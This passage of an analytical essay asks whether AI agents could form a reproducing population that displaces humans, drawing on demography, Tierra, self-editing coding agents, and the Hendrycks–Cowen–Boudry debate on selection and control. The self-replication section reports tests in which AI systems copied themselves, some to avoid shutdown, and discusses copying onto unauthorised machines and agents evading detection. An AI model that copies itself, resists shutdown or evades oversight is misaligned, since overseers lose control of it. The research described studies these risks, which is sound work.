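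The model counts only women, so replacement means one daughter each. Let H be the number of high-fertility women and L the number of low-fertility women. The first have m daughters each, with m above 1, and the second have n, with n below 1. A daughter of a high-fertility mother becomes a high-fertility adult with probability p, and a daughter of a low-fertility mother becomes a low-fertility adult with probability q. The next generation is then

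H(t+1) = pm H(t) + (1 − q)n L(t)

L(t+1) = (1 − p)m H(t) + qn L(t).

If nobody joins the high-fertility type from outside, q is 1 and the number of high-fertility women changes by a factor of pm in each generation. The whole population therefore shrinks in the long run if

pm < 1.

In other words, it is not enough for high-fertility women to have more than one daughter each. They must have more than one daughter who goes on to live as they do. If some daughters of low-fertility women switch the other way, the requirement is slightly easier to meet, and long-run growth fails if

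pm < [1 − mn + n(m − 1)q] / (1 − n).

In Arenberg and colleagues' example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. Of the daughters of high-fertility mothers, 80% have high fertility themselves, and 75% of the daughters of low-fertility mothers have low fertility. The left side of the inequality is then 0.96, which is less than the right side, about 0.975, so the population shrinks. High-fertility women eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but each generation is about 1.3% smaller than the one before.

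Family size is strongly inherited in this population. Daughters of high-fertility women have an average of 1.03 daughters, compared with 0.55 for daughters of low-fertility women. Arenberg and colleagues say the key error in the literature is to conclude from such a difference that fertility must rise above replacement.

Their example shows that decline is possible, but not that it is probable. Its numbers are close to the boundary between growth and decline, so the population takes about 50 generations to halve, and it would grow if 82% of the high-fertility daughters kept their type instead of 80%. The Amish are far from that boundary. With six children per family, m is about 3, and if 87% of the children stay, pm is about 2.6. At that retention rate, the community would stop growing only if families shrank to about 2.3 children.

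Leaving also limits the share of the population a growing group can reach. In the earlier example, a group with 1% of the population grew by 3% a year while the majority shrank by 0.5%, and the group reached half the population after 131 years. If 1% of its members leave every year, its growth rate falls to 2% and it takes about 184 years to reach half, without counting the leavers as part of the majority. If they are counted and adopt the majority's birth rate at once, the group takes about 204 years, and its share never rises above 71%.

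| Members leaving each year | Share leaving over 30 years | Time to reach half | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 131 years | 100% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 159 years | 86% |
| 1% | 26% | 204 years | 71% |
| 2% | 45% | never | 43% |
| 3% | 59% | never | 14% |

If more than 1.75% of members leave each year, the group never becomes the majority. At 2% it still grows by 1% a year, but so many people leave that they and their descendants always outnumber those who stay. Even as a minority, the group would keep the total population growing for as long as these rates held.

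The group stops growing when 3% leave each year. In a country of 100 million, a group of one million would then stay the same size while the majority shrank to about six million. At that point, the 30,000 people leaving the group each year would make up for the majority's losses. If more than 3% left, both populations would shrink towards zero, as in Arenberg and colleagues' example.

Between 10% and 15% of each Amish generation leaves the community. That is only about 0.35–0.55% a year, so departures alone would delay an Amish majority by a few decades at most. A fall in Amish birth rates is a greater threat to that majority.

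### Whether the large families will last

Arenberg and colleagues also examined whether high-fertility groups stay that way. Using surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, home to nearly 45% of the world's people, they compared how many children women had borne by age 30. In all but two of the countries, women born in the late 1980s had borne fewer, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. Postponement is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because it also appears at older ages among the earlier cohorts.

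One study divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. Fertility fell in every group, including those where it was highest. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, completed family size fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

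This pattern suggests that many high-fertility groups are just late in adopting small families. A reader on Overcoming Bias similarly reports that the fertility gap between European towns and countryside used to be much larger and has practically disappeared in many countries. But none of these groups closely resembles the Amish. A rural Indian or a churchgoing American usually shares schools, employers and media with people who have other customs. The evidence is therefore strong against forecasts that broad religious or regional groups will keep having large families, but weaker against such forecasts for small communities that keep to themselves.

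In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) measured how much inheritance has changed birth rates. He used surveys from 40 developing countries in which nearly a million women listed both their own children and their siblings. From these he estimated what average fertility would have been if large families had not supplied more than their share of the next generation.

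When fertility began to fall, the link between parents' and children's family sizes was weak, and in some places women from large families had fewer children than other women. Vogl traces this to education. Better-off parents had once had more children and given them more schooling, and these educated children had small families. In later generations, educated parents had fewer children, who got more schooling and also had small families, so the link became positive.

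In Bolivia, among women born between 1945 and 1954, the number of siblings a woman had was unrelated to the number of children she had by age 25. Among those born between 1975 and 1983, each additional sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by that age.

Even after the link strengthened, its effect on average fertility was small. In countries with total fertility rates below 3, the greater weight of large families raised the rate by about 4% on average, and by 6–10% where the effect was strongest. At a rate of 2.5, a 4% increase is 0.1 children per woman, a third of the 0.3 per generation that Collins and Page's equation implies. If fertility rose by 4% every generation, it would take about nine generations to go from 1.5 to 2.1, rather than the two implied by their equation.

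The effect could be larger in rich countries, where the link between parents' and children's family sizes is stronger. In *Cross-national patterns of intergenerational continuities in childbearing in developed countries* (2013), Murphy found a positive link across 28 countries and no sign that it was weakening. Caplan believes it is getting stronger in the United States. However, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

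Vogl's history is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts of a takeover than the size of the effect is. When schooling became more valuable, the families that had been the most fertile were among the first to have fewer children, so past fertility was a poor guide to which families would have the most descendants. The Amish face less of this pressure as long as they can make a good living without much formal education. If land became too expensive or their trades stopped paying, Amish parents would have to choose between smaller families and preparing their children for work outside the community.

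### From human groups to machines

The first premise is therefore plausible for a few closed communities, if their children stay and their families remain large for two centuries or more. They could then become the majority in some countries and end a long fall in population. But this new majority would still be human, and its growth would not show that software could reproduce or would take resources from anyone.

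One reader on Overcoming Bias objects that forecasts of a religious majority count only humans, while machines and robots also compete for resources. The reader expects technology to win but doesn't know how. But if innovation stops as the population falls, as Hanson expects, and the groups that grow afterwards restrict technology as the Amish do, those groups are unlikely to build software that can spread without human help. Such software would then have to exist before the population had fallen very far, and keep running without the engineers and factories that produced it.

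## Whether artificial agents can form a reproducing population

The second premise is that artificial agents can make further agents that resemble them, and that differences between agents pass down too. The ease of copying software isn't enough to establish this, because people copy songs and spreadsheets just as easily without creating a rival population. Whether copying amounts to reproduction depends on what counts as an individual, how much its offspring vary, and where the offspring get the hardware they run on.

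### What to count as an individual

Most current agents are built on language models, which can be counted in at least four ways. One could count each set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. One could count each running copy of the weights, loaded onto processors and answering requests. One could count each agent program, the code that gives a model tools, instructions and a memory. Or one could count a company's whole line of successive models as one.

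| Individual | Birth | Parent | Death | Inherited traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | A training run ends | The weights that training started from, if any | The last file disappears | Skills and habits stored in the numbers |
| Running copy | A machine loads the weights and starts | The copy that started it, if any | The process stops | Everything in the weights, plus any notes handed on |
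| Agent program | An altered version of the code starts working | The version before the alteration | The last working version disappears | Tools, instructions and ways of working |
| Line of models | A company or breakaway team starts a line | The line the team came from | Development stops | Methods, data and staff experience |

Running copies are the most numerous of these, but selection has the least effect among them because they differ so little. A provider may start a million copies of one model in a day, and since they are all alike, which of them stops first doesn't affect later copies. In this way they are more like the cells of one body than the members of a species. This would change if copies built up different memories and passed them on to the copies they started.

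Sets of weights differ a good deal. Many have an identifiable parent, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. Some have two parents of different kinds. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by copying one of Meta's Llama models and training the copy to imitate text produced by DeepSeek's own R1 model. The new model got its starting weights from Llama and its style of reasoning from R1. A model that a company trains from scratch has no parent in this sense, even if it closely resembles the company's previous model. The resemblance comes from the methods, the data and the staff, so traits persist across the company's line of models without passing directly from one set of weights to the next.

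Researchers disagree about whether a line of successive model versions reproduces. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes current language models as showing "persistence without descent". Retraining carries improvements forward, but he sees this as one lasting system changing over time, with no parents that leave offspring. Hendrycks sees the same history as a series of generations from which market competition eliminates the weaker ones. Part of the disagreement is only about what to count as an individual. If each version is an individual, there are generations, but a version with just one successor has not multiplied. Market competition mainly affects which companies' lines continue, and a line that outlasts its rivals has survived without reproducing.

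### Clear and marginal cases

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a way to handle such doubtful cases in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats Lewontin's conditions as a minimum that many things meet, then asks to what degree a population also has the features that let selection build complex adaptations.

In clear cases, which Godfrey-Smith calls paradigm Darwinian populations, inheritance is reliable and there is plenty of variation. A small change in an individual usually makes a small difference to its success, so improvements can accumulate. Individuals also compete, so that one's success reduces another's, and their number of offspring depends more on their own characteristics than on luck or location. In marginal cases, one or more of these features is weak. For example, if the wind blows half of a meadow's seeds onto bare rock, the other half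 will leave all the descendants, but those descendants will be no better adapted than the seeds that died.

Reproduction can be clear or marginal. A herd of buffalo that splits in two has reproduced only marginally, because each new herd is a collection of existing animals. Human reproduction is clearer, since each person starts from a single cell and one mutation in that cell can affect the whole body. Godfrey-Smith also recognises scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. A virus cannot copy itself without a cell, yet viruses evolve very quickly. A Darwinian population of programs is therefore not ruled out, even if people and their machines copy the programs.

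Software fits this scheme unevenly. Exact copies provide perfect inheritance but no variation. Random changes would add variation, but in ordinary code they usually break the program, since a single wrong character can stop it from running. A neural network's weights tolerate random changes better, because a little noise normally alters the network's behaviour only slightly. The number of copies may also have little to do with the program itself. A model that spreads because its maker has a popular phone to install it on resembles the seeds that happened to land on soil.

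### Programs that copied themselves

Experiments in small artificial worlds show that software can form a fairly clear Darwinian population. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, trace such experiments back to Darwin, a game created at Bell Labs in 1961 in which each program was written to stop the others from running. They distinguish these worlds from evolutionary computation, in which a researcher scores every candidate and makes the next generation from the best. Self-replicating programs live, copy themselves and die without being scored, and those that live longer tend to leave more copies.

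The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* in 1991. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory. He ran it inside a simulated computer with its own instruction set, so its descendants could not run anywhere else. The simulation introduced occasional errors, and when memory filled up it deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

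Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying instructions and reproduced by running a neighbour's. These parasites could not reproduce alone, but with a full-length program nearby they could be copied faster because they were only about half as long. Full-length programs then evolved that the parasites could not exploit, and later ones used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. According to Schmidgall and Hays, a single ancestor in Tierra could give rise to tens of thousands of different programs.

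Nobody had designed the parasites or had any use for them. They spread because they were good at getting copied, which is what selection favours when nobody chooses which programs to keep. In Avida, a later system, programs evolved the ability to solve logic problems, which earned them extra processor time.

Schmidgall and Hays ran a simpler experiment with small neural networks in a row of 32 cells. Each network had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and it died when the pole fell. While it lived, it had a constant chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. Around the 225th network, the average rose to 1,500 steps, and some time after the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole. Its copies soon filled the row, and no more networks died.

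Births must also have stopped, because a copy could only go into an empty cell. Selection therefore ended once it had produced an individual that did not die. Software has no natural lifespan, so a population of programs will keep evolving only if new space keeps appearing or something keeps removing old programs.

The environment copied the networks in this experiment; they did not copy themselves. Tierra's ancestor program did copy itself, but it needed only 80 instructions, and Ray's machine supplied processor time and memory without the program having to obtain them. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Although Tierra shows that programs can evolve by natural selection, it is not evidence that large models could obtain what they need to reproduce.

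### Agents that rewrite their own code

Tierra depended on random errors, which would be far too slow a way to improve a modern agent. A language model can make deliberate changes instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to create a growing family of coding agents, each an edited version of an earlier one. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes each change first and tests it afterwards.

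The process starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats the following steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being the parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and adds the feature to a copy of its code.
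3. The system tests the child on coding problems. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A run produced 80 new agents, one per round, and took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks from open-source projects. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 30.7% and the original 14.2%. The agents had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

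The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems used for testing during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many scores partly selects for luck and a good fit to the particular problems, so the SWE-bench gain, which also comes from a subset, may be somewhat overstated.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad change held back all later agents. In the full system, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents. An archive lets such agents have descendants, whereas always editing the current best agent would have eliminated them.

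The improvements were heritable and lay in the agent program rather than in the model that powered it. The agents had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the best descendant still outperformed the original agent when Zhang and colleagues substituted other models. It scored 59.5% against the original's 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% against 23.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent program may be the easiest of the four candidates to recognise as a reproducing individual, because it has one parent, a definite moment of creation and heritable traits that can be read in its code.

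It is still an unusual population. The archive keeps every agent that works, so none of them dies, and the rule for choosing parents favours agents with few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.4, so the weaker agent is four times as likely to be the next parent. This is a sensible way to search for new ideas, but nature has no such penalty for having many offspring.

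The agents could not alter this rule or the archive. They also did not inherit the language model, which did the reasoning and stayed fixed throughout. Later work has loosened some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is. Another successor, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). An agent with full control over its own code would still need access to a model and a machine to run it on.

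### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves, including the model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, asked each of 32 systems to create a separate running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a machine it could access. Eleven succeeded in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

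Pan and colleagues mainly used models with publicly available weights, because a copy of a hosted model, such as those OpenAI offered at the time, would still depend on the provider's server. If the provider shut down the server, both the original and the copy would stop. In the terms of the earlier table, such a system has copied its agent program but not its weights.

One successful copy does not make a population, since the copy might be unable to copy itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asked language models to write self-replicating programs and checked for a working "grandchild", a copy made by a copy. Seven programs passed, five written by leading models and two by open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. None came from the smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines.

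The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured the individual abilities a model would need to copy itself. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. But the institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". Its tests used simplified versions of real-world tasks, and models were weakest at setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running.

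Success rates on individual stages can easily overstate a system's chance of completing a whole attempt. If an attempt had four stages and a system passed each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts. Real stages are not independent, since a system good at one is probably good at the rest, which would make complete success more likely. But being caught at any stage could end the attempt.

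More recent models have done better at the complete task. In a laboratory test by the research group Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and the earlier Claude Opus 4 6% of the time, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report. In Anthropic's experiments on smaller models, those below 30 billion parameters could manage many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed it, but in simplified tests that left out some security measures. The UK institute's judgement about real-world conditions is therefore becoming outdated, but the newer results also come from controlled tests.

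It is less clear whether any system would copy itself without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of this by the end of 2025. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on another task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. But they designed the scenario to test whether this could happen, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. Selection depends less on why the first copy was made than on whether copying continues.

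Copying continues only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one lasting successor before it stops. A closed religious community has to meet the same condition, except that it loses children who leave rather than copies that are shut down. If 13% of attempts succeed and a copy makes four attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves about 0.52 successors. A thousand copies would dwindle to one or two within ten generations. With at least eight attempts per copy, the number would grow. Growth therefore depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts, which in turn depends on how quickly people notice the copies and remove them.

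### Who makes the body

A bacterium turns sugar and minerals into a second bacterium. A program that copies itself to another computer reproduces its information but doesn't make a new computer. Its equivalent of a body is the chips and power supply it needs to run, and these come from a human economy of mines, factories, power stations and data centres.

A copy also needs access to computers. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article on these tests, notes that renting a server normally involves an account, a payment and some kind of identity check, though a program might avoid these by using machines without their owners' permission. A copy does not necessarily need a data centre. In a demonstration by Anthropic, one model ran slowly across 15 cheap television boxes. According to Albeu, the researcher Matthew Gray thinks unauthorised copying may be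 more likely inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software for running powerful models.

A population of agents could depend on the human economy without depending on human consent. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, it would be a scaffolded population, like a virus, and viruses can seriously harm the hosts they depend on. But a virus that killed every host would soon die out too. Similarly, agents that multiplied on existing computers and drove out the people who make and repair those computers would decline as the hardware wore out.

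To reproduce in the full sense, machines would have to run the whole chain of production, from raw materials to working chips, with little or no human labour. Moravec expected machines to manage this, but computers still depend on people, as Butler remarked of machines, despite progress in copying the software that runs on them.

The second premise is therefore easier to accept for displacement in number or influence than for absolute displacement. Agent programs already vary and inherit traits, and people can supply enough hardware for a great many of them. An agent population that reduced human numbers for centuries would also have to produce its own hardware, or keep enough people alive and working to produce it. If it depended on people, the partnership might be very unequal, but agents would not simply have replaced humans.

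### One individual instead of two populations

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and their AI devices could combine into new individuals, so that humans and AI would no longer be separate populations. Evolution has repeatedly combined independent things in this way. Genes joined to form chromosomes, and two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions in individuality.

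His central condition is that children inherit the partnership as well as their genes. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and required parents to copy their devices' contents onto their children's. The devices could not reproduce by themselves, but each pair of person and device would have parents and offspring. Selection would act on the pairs if they differed in ways that affected how many children the human had, and if offspring inherited those differences.

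Rainey uses the term "ecological scaffold" for an outside arrangement that makes selection act on groups in this way. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells, where equal numbers of each made a well look yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 wells furthest from yellow and used each remaining well to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the wells were still yellow. Where the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green bacteria had taken over completely because they grew faster.

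Selection among wells thus overcame selection among cells, even though the bacteria had no natural tendency to reproduce as a mixed group. But the researchers had to keep imposing the rule. The experiment did not test whether partners could evolve to stay together after the rule ends, as they can in mathematical models. The equivalent for humans and AI would be an enforced custom that lasted for many human generations.

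Rainey's 2026 article describes three ways AI could take part in human evolution. A lasting AI system that never reproduces could change which people have the most children, but this alone would create no new individual. Reproducing AI lineages and humans could come to depend on each other, as in other symbioses. Or AI could become part of how children develop, so that each child inherits a human–AI pairing from its parents. Rainey considers this third possibility the clearest candidate for a transition to a new kind of individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that, in all cases, the combination itself must vary, reproduce and transmit its organisation for such a transition to occur.

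In a 2025 article, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg describe a possible division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the centre for information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). They suggest that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). They also warn that AI could instead evolve under natural selection by itself, with unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable results.

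If humans and AI did form such an individual, "displacement" would not describe what happened to humans, because one population can displace another only if the two are separate. Every birth of a combined individual would include a human birth, so the more these individuals multiplied, the more humans there would be.

Humans might still lose a great deal. Mitochondria, the parts of complex cells that supply energy, descend from bacteria that once lived freely. They now exist in enormous numbers but have lost most of their genes and are controlled by the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, noting that many past transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But people might reasonably care less about the whole than about what happens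 to the parts, in this case humans.

The idea has had a cautious reception. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 article, calls this line of enquiry "more speculative" than the others in the issue. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the framework but points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a single mind, which would require further organisation.

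A more practical difficulty is that AI changes much faster than human generations do. A child might receive a copy of its parents' assistant at birth, but the software would probably be replaced many times before the child grew up. If companies send everyone the same updates, the child's assistant will be about as similar to the neighbours' as to the parents'. The pairs would then differ mainly in their human members, and selection would act on people much as it does now. Rainey's condition could still hold if families kept long personal records that shaped each new version. However, Rainey doubts that the information passed down could be free of outside influence, and worries that governments or religious groups might use it to control behaviour.

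Businesses might provide a faster route. They vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in a portable AI system, people could copy the system elsewhere and recruit staff to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour firms that produced successful descendants. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people according to how well they comply with the system.

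These firms would hire existing people rather than produce new ones, so the firms could multiply without any increase in the human population. A version that needed half as many staff might well spread faster than its rivals, and nothing in the process would stop the number of staff needed from falling to zero. Humans and AI would share a fate only while the combination could not reproduce without human children. If it could, as these firms could, its spread would again count as displacement.

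## Who decides which systems are copied

The third premise is that people lose control over which agents get copied. At present, companies choose which models to train and release, and customers choose which ones to keep using, so people control selection much as dog breeders do. But a company that must match its rivals or go out of business may have little choice. Since 2023, a few biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether competition already selects AI systems regardless of what people want, and over what would put the systems beyond human control.

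### Selection by competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to shape the systems. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

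He illustrates the first premise with a gradual handover. A company has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions and checks its work. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and just asks for a new campaign based on past successes. It may then give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can do the job well. Companies that hold back lose business to those that go ahead. Nobody wants to give up control, but they do so because at each step keeping it costs more than giving up a little more.

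To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy it. He also imagines two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive even if it has no desire to.

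Hendrycks finds evidence in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models have picked up abilities that their makers did not expect. This history shows that developers will accept systems they understand less well if those systems perform better, but not that the newer systems are more selfish. Hendrycks also describes how users left Internet Explorer for browsers that served them better, despite Microsoft's efforts to keep them. He uses this as an example of evolution outside biology, but it suggests that competition can favor systems that serve their users.

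Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's information to spread at the expense of others, and he includes an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job. A mechanical loom would also count as selfish by that definition, although he distinguishes agents from products such as cars because agents can act to protect their own position. The broad definition makes his second premise easier to accept than his conclusion, because weavers could lose their jobs to looms while people still decided how many looms to build.

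### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen wanted to see a formal model before accepting such an extreme estimate, since economics and evolutionary biology have many such models. He named two things the model should include.

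First, people reuse and recommend the systems that please them, so at least for a while AIs will evolve to please people. Few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can use principal–agent contracts, in which one party rewards another for results because it cannot observe the other's effort. In the standard theory, such a contract can work as well as full supervision if the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk will do less than it should, though usually still a fair amount. If an AI did no work, people might stop investing in it, and its lineage would end.

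Even a very small model shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that ruthless agents earn their users a fraction g more than scrupulous ones in each round of adoption, and spread in proportion. Suppose also that users or regulators catch and withdraw a fraction d of the ruthless agents in each round. The ratio of ruthless to scrupulous agents then changes each round by a factor of

(1 + g)(1 − d).

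Ruthless agents gain ground only if d, the share of them caught in each round, is below g / (1 + g), where g is their advantage. With an advantage of 10% and a starting share of 1%, they make up half of the total after 48 rounds if nobody catches any. If people catch 5% of them in each round, it takes about 104 rounds. If people catch 10%, the ruthless agents slowly disappear.

Hendrycks in effect assumes that g is substantial and d is small. Cowen doubts that g is even positive, because most users would not want such an agent. Neither offers a measurement. Hendrycks partly answers the point about pleasing people by arguing that a system can spread by only appearing useful. When people reward a model for answers they believe, they also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. A user also may not object to ruthlessness that hurts only somebody else.

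Contracts work only if they offer a reward that the system responds to and cannot get more easily some other way. Cowen is right that the conclusion does not follow without a model. But with his two additions, ruthless agents could become either more or less common, depending on how often people notice what their agents are doing.

### Dogs, cats and the control of reproduction

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal sense, set by Lewontin's conditions, includes dog breeding. But his prediction of selfishness is based on evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed. Biologists can often ignore the difference, as Hendrycks points out, but it matters when predicting which traits will spread.

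Dog breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without supervision go feral, and blind selection resumes. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems clearly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other models. If AI systems began to copy themselves unsupervised, with some variation among the copies, they would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich would then share Hendrycks's fears.

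They say that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Such systems might be terrible, but they would still be domesticated because people would have chosen their traits.

Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power to show that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Some early critics predicted that competition would make nuclear power more dangerous, but its safety standards rose. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand its inner workings much less well. But for most of history plant breeders knew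 nothing about DNA, and they still chose which plants to breed, although they sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

This reply refutes the claim that competition alone produces selfish systems. But aviation is a favourable example, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and soon becomes widely known. If an agent cheats its user's competitors, the user may never notice the harm, or may even profit from it. Regulators can supply the missing penalty, as they helped to do for aircraft, but a breeder's control over reproduction does not.

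Hendrycks also makes a fair point that the comparison with dogs does not answer. In an appendix, he says he ignores the difference between artificial and natural selection because people who choose under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. He writes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A poultry farmer whose rivals raise faster-growing birds may have to do the same, whatever he thinks of the practice. If so, he loses much of his control over which traits to breed for, without the chickens gaining any.

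Competition can thus leave every firm unable to control which kinds of system spread, even though the systems still depend on firms for every copy. This might allow agents to become very numerous, or to acquire traits that hardly anyone would have chosen. But it would not by itself let them keep multiplying after people stop paying for them, which absolute displacement would probably require.

### Breeding for intelligence

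In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI scientist Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry joined the dispute with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control selection, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection is uncontrolled.

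Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same line between domestication and going feral. The two sides disagree about how secure the breeders' control is. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the comparison with domestication falsely reassuring. Farmers bred for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a maize plant, which made no difference to their control of the animals and plants. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive capacity. People can control cattle because they are cleverer than cattle, and each gain in an AI system's capacity reduces that advantage.

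Boudry replies that greater capacity does not bring a desire to escape. Programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength, and the programs now easily beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Both comparisons are weaker than they look. Breeders selected for tameness, which made animals easier to control, but they did not have to make the animals much more intelligent at the same time. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have one. Extra ability only makes a chess program better at chess, but a system that writes software and operates other computers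 could use it in many ways, including to copy itself.

Boudry also answers an objection about ability with a point about motive. A capable system can spread without wanting to escape if a user tells it to, and researchers began most of the self-copying tests with such an instruction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have not shown that selecting for intelligence produces disobedience, but they have a good case that it makes control easier to lose, because a more capable system needs less help from whoever releases it.

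### Many breeders

Another objection is that Boudry and Friederich seem to assume central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them. Hobbyists, customers and competitors then influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but an online platform may favour systems that hold people's attention or get past its filters, and criminals may favour skill at attacking computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming.

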